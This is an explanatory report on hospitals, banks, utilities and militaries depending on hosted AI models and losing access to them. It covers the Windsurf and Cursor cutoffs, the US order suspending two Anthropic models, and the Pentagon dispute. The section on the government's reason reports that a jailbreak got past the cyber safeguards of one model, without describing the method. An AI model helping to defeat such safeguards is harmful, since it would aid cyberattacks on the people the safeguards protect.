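# Dependence on hosted AI in critical operations and the risk of losing access

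## What does it mean to depend on a hosted AI model?

A hosted AI model runs on computers owned by its developer or a cloud company, and customers pay to use it over a network without receiving a copy. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly work this way. A customer's software sends a request to a data centre, the model computes an answer there, and the software receives it, usually within seconds.

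Hospitals, banks, power companies and armed forces have begun to use AI on these terms. They are critical operators, meaning organisations whose failure would endanger life, security or an essential service, so it matters who can cut off their access to the model and how well they could cope without it. Remote control can also protect people, because it lets the company cut off criminals.

### One request, and everyone who can stop it

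In ambient documentation, software listens to a doctor's consultation and drafts the clinical note. The hospital has probably bought the tool ready-made, from a specialist firm or from the company that runs its patient records. Patient-records companies are well placed to sell such tools because doctors already use their software. Epic, a large American one, keeps adding AI to its existing screens. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with Epic's tool for office visits. A company that builds another company's model into its own product is called an integrator.

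The integrator's software turns the speech into text, adds instructions about how a note should look, and sends both through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model. Each request includes a credential that identifies the paying account, which may well belong to the integrator. If so, the provider, the company that supplies the model, sees one customer even though the integrator may serve hundreds of hospitals, and the hospital has no contract with the provider.

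The request then reaches a data centre, often one belonging to a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The cloud company's systems check the credential and pass the text to machines that hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Running the model requires a copy of the weights and enough hardware, so anyone without both must rely on someone else to run it. The provider's filters may screen the text on its way in and the draft note on its way out.

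Every party along this route can stop the request. The hospital's own IT department can turn the tool off. The integrator can drop the product or get into a dispute with its supplier. The cloud company can suspend the account or have an outage. The provider can refuse the request, or slow down or close the account, and a government with authority over any of these companies can order it to block access. The doctor sees only that the note has not appeared. In The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), Roy Ka-Wei Lee imagines the same thing happening to a bank customer abroad, whose AI assistant stops halfway through an identity check because the model it relies on is no longer available. Lee writes that "access is not the same as control", though an organisation may feel that it "has" AI because it can use it.

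### Four ways of supplying a model

How many of these parties hold a switch depends on how the customer gets the model.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can end service | What the customer has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The provider, or a cloud company working with it | Provider, cloud company, integrator if there is one, and their governments | Its own data and prompts |
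| Dedicated cloud region | Usually the cloud company, in a separate part of its network for one class of customer | Cloud company and governments; the provider by contract, and sometimes technically | Its own data and prompts |
| Licensed weights on the customer's hardware | The customer, under licence | The provider can end the licence and withhold new versions; whether it can stop the running copy depends on the software around it | Possibly a working model |
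| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nobody can recall the copy; the customer's own government can forbid its use | A working model, and the job of running it |

Real arrangements do not always fit these categories, and two customers of the same provider can be exposed to it very differently. The US military has used special government versions of Claude, the model made by Anthropic, since March 2025, and gets them through contractors and cloud companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August in a dispute between the company and the government, neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model after handing it over. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts either. Its usage policy, the provider's written rules on what customers may do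 with the model, therefore binds the military only as a contract. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, by contrast, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025 and ran into refusals, which Anthropic then worked with its partners to lift.

An organisation that uses an open-weight model does not depend on the model's provider for access, though these models are usually somewhat less capable than closed ones. It can still depend on a host. If it rents the model from a hosting company, it relies on that company much as it would on any other host, except that it can take the same weights to a competitor.

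### What a loss looks like, and who decides on it

The clearest way to lose access is termination, in which the provider closes the account permanently. Suspension may be reversed, but on the first day a hospital would notice little difference between the two. Revocation covers both, whether the provider acts on its own or a government orders it. Throttling is milder, and means that the provider limits the number of requests or slows its responses. A clinic might get its notes in the evening as a result, but for a security team in the middle of an attack, throttling might be as bad as an outage.

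Other losses happen while the service is still running. A provider can change its usage policy to prohibit work it allowed last month. It can also tighten its safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests. Answers can also change because the provider has put a different model behind the same name. The weights of a deployed model stay fixed, so the model does not drift as it ages. According to the court record, Claude cannot be updated like conventional software, so Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. A provider retires a model when it withdraws it from all customers as planned, usually with notice.

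A customer's remedies depend on who decides to withdraw access. If the provider decides, for commercial, legal or safety reasons, a customer with a contract can at least point to it. If the provider's government decides, a foreign customer has little standing to object. This happened in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers to comply with a US directive about foreign nationals.

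A customer's own government can also cut off access. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only on March 2, when it was already disabling Claude. The court has since held that the order was unlawful retaliation, six months after the agencies had complied with it. A private copy of the weights would not have helped them, because the order covered all use of the company's technology. Holding the weights protects a customer from its supplier and, to a large extent, from its supplier's government, but not from the customer's own government.

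### Why this differs from losing ordinary software

If the provider of a hosted AI model goes out of business or ends a contract, the model stops working for the customer at the next request. Software installed on the customer's own machines will often keep running after the company that made it fails or ends the contract. Security patches stop and something eventually breaks, but the customer may have months to find a replacement.

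Much ordinary software now runs in the cloud too, and a hospital that rents its records system over the internet already risks losing it suddenly. The difficulty of substituting one product for another is more particular to AI. A company that moves its accounts to a new database can check that the totals agree, but two language models given the same patient's history will write different notes, with different omissions, and both may be acceptable. They will also refuse different requests. Instructions that the integrator spent months refining for one model may work poorly on another, and the tests that persuaded the hospital the old tool was safe are little evidence about the new one.

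The court found that the US military and its cloud companies run their own security tests and evaluations before approving each new Claude model, even though the supplier hasn't changed. They compare the model's responses with earlier baselines and with human answers. A critical operator that switched providers in an emergency would have to rush this work or skip it.

### How much do critical operators use hosted models?

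Nobody has a reliable count of the organisations that depend on hosted AI. Surveys cover AI in general, generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code), or AI from outside suppliers, and none of these is quite the same as hosted AI. A bank can buy a model and run it in its own building, and a hospital's "self-developed" tool may work by sending prompts to another company's API. The figures give a rough idea of exposure, but they don't show how many organisations would be in trouble after a cutoff.

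Much of the effect of a cutoff also depends on what the AI does. In office use, such as drafting, summarising and writing code, a cutoff causes delay and a backlog. In operational use, the output feeds directly into the essential service, such as a treatment, a payment, a switching decision on the grid or a military operation. Some tasks fall between the two. For example, summarising a patient's chart is office work, but the nurse on the next shift may act on the summary.

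British finance has some of the best data on this dependence. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms, of which 86% use AI, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported. Third parties supply 39% of all the AI systems, but 53% of those that firms rate as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Highly material systems make up only about 7% of the total, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, but suddenly losing them would do the most harm, and reliance on third parties has grown fastest among them. Only about 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, against 77% for their own, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The three largest suppliers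 account for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, so two banks that use different models may still share a data centre operator.

British firms have been more cautious about handing over decisions. Of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Nearly half (46%) let agents act within preset rules, and 2% gave them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to use them in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

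The picture worldwide is similar. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on outside foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to their needs, and 76% used OpenAI's. Four of the five most common uses were back-office work. But more than half of these firms were fintechs, and 39% of traditional institutions relied on servers on their own premises or a local cloud, compared with 23% of fintechs. The averages therefore probably overstate how much an ordinary high-street bank depends on distant servers.

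*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) drew on responses from 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI in 2025, more than double the rate of the year before. Ambient documentation was the most common use, at 73%. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from their records company. The survey did not cover where the models ran.

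Clinical use is harder to measure. Richwine and colleagues found that 54% of hospitals used AI for clinical decision support, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* reported that the research firm KLAS found such tools still in pilot phases that same year. The hospital survey counted older predictive models alongside generative ones and did not separate trials from routine use, so 54% is best read as an upper limit. A third of hospitals also used generative AI to summarise charts for nursing handoffs.

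In defence, the largest usage figures are for office work. The Pentagon's platform GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 to cut drudgery for staff, and its users rose from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Fortune (2026) put the figure at 1.7 million by the start of September, in a workforce of about 3 million. Staff use special government versions of commercial models. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* notes that the department has cleared its version of Gemini for controlled unclassified information. User counts do not measure how many people would struggle without the tool, and they are even less informative about operations. The military's terms for Claude did at least permit operational use in foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

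Energy has the weakest figures. In a Deloitte survey reported by the trade magazine T&D World, 68% of utilities were piloting or deploying generative AI, and S&P Global found that 35% of energy and utility companies called it "fully integrated". Both figures combine departments such as billing with the control room, where the stakes are highest and hosted models may be largely absent. A slide in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the US national laboratory NLR, lists cloud services as "currently" not allowed under the security rules for the North American grid. A slide is weaker evidence than the rule itself, but the laboratory's tool for sorting control-room alarms is consistent with it, since the tool, as NLR describes it, runs an AI model on the premises. EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, has designed an assistant that answers operators'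 plain-English questions about alarms, and in April 2026 was offering it free for testing.

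## When have AI companies cut customers off?

Two well-documented cases come from the market for coding tools. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its models from Windsurf, an AI code editor, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, a rival editor. Both editors are integrators, like the firm that sells a hospital its note-taking software. Each provider acted because one of its competitors was buying the editor.

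Neither company runs an essential service, and a power company is unlikely to be bought by an AI developer. The cases are informative because both sides argued in public, putting the notice, reasons and outcome on record. They don't show how often cutoffs happen, because a provider has little reason to announce that it closed an ordinary customer's account.

### Windsurf, June 2025

In the spring of 2025, news emerged that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf for about $3 billion. Many Windsurf users worked with Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic gave other popular coding tools direct access to Claude 4 on launch day but did not give it to Windsurf.

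In early June Anthropic went further and told Windsurf that it was ending nearly all of its direct access to three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of 3.7 Sonnet. TechCrunch's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complaining of "less than five days of notice." Windsurf's own *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now published by Cognition, the AI company that later bought Windsurf, says the notice was less than a week.

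Windsurf already bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but it could not find enough in a few days to serve everyone, so it removed access for free and trial users and warned the rest to expect shortages. Users who had lost access could open their own Anthropic account and enter its credential in the editor ("bring your own key"). Windsurf also cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to switch. The company did not say how much of its work ran on the withdrawn models, but the share was probably not small, because it had wanted to keep Anthropic's models among those it recommended.

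Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", which planned to take over Windsurf, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity (The Decoder, *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf*, 2025). The shortage may have been real, but it does not explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access in particular, and Windsurf says it was willing to pay for the capacity throughout. The planned takeover is the better explanation, though the two reasons are compatible, because a company that cannot serve everyone will tend to drop a customer it expects to lose anyway.

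OpenAI's purchase then fell through. On July 16, about six weeks after the cutoff, Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the ones it had lost.

### Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, became an AI developer in February 2026 when it absorbed his firm xAI, which makes the Grok models. In June it agreed to buy Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Two weeks after the purchase closed on August 14, OpenAI told SpaceX on August 28 that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor and proposed shutting off access on November 12, 76 days later.

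OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Twitter, which Musk had bought and which is now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract also allowed OpenAI to cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership, so OpenAI would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

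Some observers saw a commercial motive. The market research firm IDC, in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), argued that the withdrawal made access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI and Musk had also spent much of the year fighting in court. Outsiders cannot easily separate these motives. OpenAI was willing to keep serving the same programmers inside Cursor as long as they paid OpenAI directly, which is consistent with both distrust of the company in the middle and a wish to take over its customers.

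It is also unclear how much Cursor stood to lose. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of the editor's user traffic. He had reason to play down the loss, and many people online did not believe him. No independent measurement has settled the question. Even if the figure is right, its meaning depends on what counts as traffic. An editor that suggests code as people type may send many small requests to a cheap model and far fewer, much larger ones to an expensive model. An average also hides the teams that had built their work around OpenAI's models and would have had to move nearly all of it.

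Cursor already offered Claude, Gemini and Grok from other suppliers, and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had itself cut off a code editor a year earlier.

OpenAI also said programmers could keep using its models in Cursor by bringing their own API key, installing Codex as an extension, or connecting through an account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. According to an OpenAI help page, a customer's own key or cloud account would work for chat and for agents running on the programmer's own computer, but not for autocomplete, agents running in the cloud, scheduled automations, or software that called Cursor through its API. A person at a keyboard could switch over in a few minutes, but jobs that ran unattended would have needed a different model or tool. Manual workarounds will likewise help critical operators less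 the more deeply they have built a model into automatic processes.

The shutoff did not happen. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when November 12 came. On December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build that week, and it now offers the whole GPT-6 family. OpenAI said that the agreement includes stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both teams had made it possible. A provider that supplies a rival developer has reason to worry that the rival could train its own models on the outputs. The protections on outputs are some evidence that OpenAI's stated concern was genuine, though it may also have been a bargaining position.

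Cursor's users therefore never lost the OpenAI models they already had, but they went without new ones. From August, OpenAI refused to supply future models, including Astra, the flagship it was about to release, and Cursor got Astra only with the December agreement. Windsurf had likewise missed the launch of Claude 4 before it lost the older models. Withholding new versions is milder than a cutoff and attracts less attention, but models improve every few months, so it soon puts an integrator behind its competitors.

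### What the notice was worth

Windsurf got less than five days' notice, while Cursor, a company in the same business, got 76. Their contracts partly explain the difference. OpenAI wrote that it was giving Cursor the maximum notice the contract provided for, which implies that it could have given less. A customer in a worse dispute with its provider cannot count on as much goodwill. EU rules on switching between cloud services would not help, because they only protect customers who choose to leave a provider, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out.

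Five days is enough for a company whose editor already offers several models to change the default and apologise. A hospital or a bank would have to adapt and retest its tool, and would barely have started in that time. Eleven weeks might be enough for a tool that drafts text, if the operator had already chosen a second supplier, but it would leave little margin for anything that feeds into treatment or payments.

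Customers had other warnings besides the formal notice. SpaceX announced its purchase of Cursor in June, about five months before the proposed shutoff. Anyone who knew about the quarrel between Musk and OpenAI could have started preparing then. Windsurf's customers could also have read about OpenAI's plans before Anthropic acted, but they had much less time.

A hospital will not become a competitor of Anthropic or OpenAI, but one of their competitors might well buy the firm that supplies the hospital's note-taking software. The hospital would then be exposed, as Cursor's programmers were, to a dispute between two companies over a contract it had never seen. It might also be worse off than they were, because a programmer can paste a new key into an editor, while a hospital can do so only if its supplier has built the product to allow it. A hospital can prepare by finding out which AI provider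 each tool relies on and asking each supplier for prompt warning if its ownership or its supply of models is about to change.

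## What happened when the US government ordered two models withdrawn?

On the evening of Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to block foreigners from using both models, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Customers got no notice; by comparison, Windsurf had complained about getting less than five days. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days later.

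### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which is useful both to people defending computer systems and to people attacking them. Anthropic released both versions on June 9. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders, could use it. This arrangement is an example of trusted access, in which a provider gives wider permissions to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

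At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he wrote that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction applied in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

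Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A single paying account may serve thousands of people whose nationality the provider has never checked. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including customers who used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *The Once and Future Fable 5* quotes a count of more than 100. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the exemption extended to the partners' foreign employees. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

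Lutnick's second letter did not restore access to Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This sequence made some sense because the government could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public. For a few days, however, a power company's access depended on whether the annex listed it.

On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. According to Lutnick's letter, as reported by 9to5Mac, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, but the company promised customers of the three big cloud providers only that it would restore access "as quickly as possible". Businesses that bought the model through a cloud provider may therefore have waited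 longer than individual subscribers.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. The fullest account of the government's thinking came from David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates his account that a partner trusted by both sides had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

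Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the technique narrow and said it had turned up only a few minor, already known weaknesses. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government. After two weeks of tests, it added that less capable models, including some from its competitors, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models for flaws of this size, no leading company could release a new one. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

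Anthropic has the better public case on the severity of the jailbreak. It named the models it had tested, and outsiders can try most of them, whereas the government disclosed no specific threat. However, Anthropic had a strong reason to play the problem down. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

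The public record is less clear about how Anthropic behaved that Friday. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate, but outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic later trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the restored model is slightly more restrictive for programmers.

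Some observers suspected that the order was revenge. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when Trump ordered federal agencies to drop its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. The company accepted that governments should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a fair and open procedure.

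### How export law came to cover a hosted model

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau usually sets controls by publishing a rule, but it can also send a single company an is-informed letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to certain buyers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, and it took effect without public notice or comment.

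He relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

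Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order applied to people and companies from every foreign country. The firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer in Berlin who sends a prompt to Claude receives text, while the weights stay in the data centre. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that letting someone abroad use software in the cloud is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry has relied on these opinions since, and they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote his letter.

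Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. That is reasonable, but the opinions are stronger evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle a doubt.

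To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. The rule might well apply to an Anthropic engineer from India who works directly with the weights. An ordinary user never sees the weights, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

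Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one possible government reply, that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory could copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This process is known as distillation. But the regulations exempt finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them, so in the past the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to make access count as release.

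Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers a theory that may be better. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helps a user build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. But Lutnick restricted all use of the two models, and most of their answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

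Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who wrote after reading the letter have been more doubtful, in large part because the order is so broad.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

A court nearly had to rule on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, was building Fable 5 into its products for drafting and managing cases. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the US government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion did not blame its supplier, writing in its complaint that Anthropic had complied "under threat of enforcement consequences" (quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*).

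Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that no existing category of export control covered access to a hosted model. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on the merits, so the government can try the same theory again.

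A court ruling may also come too late to help the next customer. A court found Trump's February order against Anthropic unlawful six months after he gave it. A three-week shutdown will usually end before a court can decide whether it was legal, and a hospital or bank would have to get through those weeks without the model.

### Who lost what

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The specific cases on record are more modest, and the clearest is that of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. On June 1, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to let ENISA into Project Glasswing. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, lists the agency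 among the participants that lost access after the order. ENISA could have used the model for only a few days, if at all, so the order probably disrupted its plans for the model rather than work that already relied on it.

Many of the organisations that defend important systems kept their access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model that had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities. About 200 of them, including the US government, had been using it. Lutnick's order did not mention Mythos Preview, and seems to have been based more on product names than on what the models could do. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, had both confirmed that they still had access. OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After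 US Order* noted that banks were also still using it.

Other critical operators had never had access to Mythos. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank had already told eurozone banks in May that lack of access was "no excuse for doing nothing" about cyberattacks, according to the World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026). Security experts gave the same advice to companies that run industrial equipment, which BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) summarized three days after the order as "You don't need Mythos." None of these reports describes a hospital, bank or power company that had to interrupt its services.

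The damage was small partly because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time for a careful operator to test a model, let alone build a process around it. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, so most customers could go back to the one they had been using on Monday. These models included Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best widely available model until that week.

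Customers whose software switched to the newest model automatically were most at risk. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned about such set-ups in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to, and found out only when its requests failed. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to search their internal tools for anything that still called the suspended models. Before rerouting work to another model, they were also to check whether their own validation procedures or industry rules required a new review.

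The episode is therefore better evidence of how fast a government can act than of how much harm follows. Neither of Lutnick's legal arguments depended on the models being new. The same letter about a model that hospitals had used for a year would have taken effect just as quickly, and the hospitals might have found it harder to go back to an older version.

### Does the United States now license AI models?

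On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their most capable models, which it could review for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes in *License to model* (2026) that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

After the Anthropic order, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

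By then several analysts had concluded that the United States was in effect licensing AI models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called this a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) thought the delay of GPT-5.6 showed that the government was not singling out Anthropic. Together, the two cases suggest a wider policy, though they do not rule out a grudge against Anthropic as well.

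Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the argument at most length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together amount to one. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to whoever releases the next powerful model. OpenAI had no legal duty to hold GPT-5.6 back, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market in one evening, and any company that receives a request from the same officials will remember that.

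The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability, and the delay lasted twelve days. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) thinks the June order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, even if the response was out of proportion, and should not be mistaken for the deliberate "kill switch" against allies that some in Europe saw in it.

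The dispute is hard to settle because the framework is secret. The White House says it finished the document on August 1 but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) recounts that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued on September 1 to obtain the document, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner wrote about the subject again in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for the legal publication Lawfare. If a company had refused a request and released its model without suffering for it, that would be good evidence that the system is voluntary, but outsiders have no way of knowing whether any company has done so.

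"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, which waited for the government's approval and then got it. But an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal, which customers could use to guess which models are at risk. The Atlantic Council's proposals would supply some of this. They include public criteria for restricting a model, a notice period, written findings sent to Congress within 48 hours, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The notice period would help critical operators most. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted nineteen days.

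A staged release determines who gets the strongest tools first, though hospitals and grid operators keep the tools they already have. A two-week delay can matter to a security team whose attackers may soon have something similar. Operators outside the United States have the least information to plan with. One question Conner found still open in October was whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

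## Can a supplier switch off a model inside a military network?

In March 2026, three months before the Commerce Department's letter, a senior Pentagon official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic answered that it had no way to do either. The dispute went before two courts and produced an unusually detailed public record of how much control a supplier keeps over a model once a military customer has it.

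A supplier might be able to change or stop a model already running on a military network, shape how the next version behaves, or refuse to supply anything more. The evidence shows that Anthropic cannot change or stop a copy running on the military's networks. It does decide how new versions behave, and the two courts disagreed about whether that makes it a security risk.

### Two limits and a deadline

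American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and seem to have been happy with it for most of that time. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who decided one of the two cases, found that Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for ordinary customers, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

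In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for its staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that condition standard for the department's AI contracts in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a series of emails to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing laws were not written to address.

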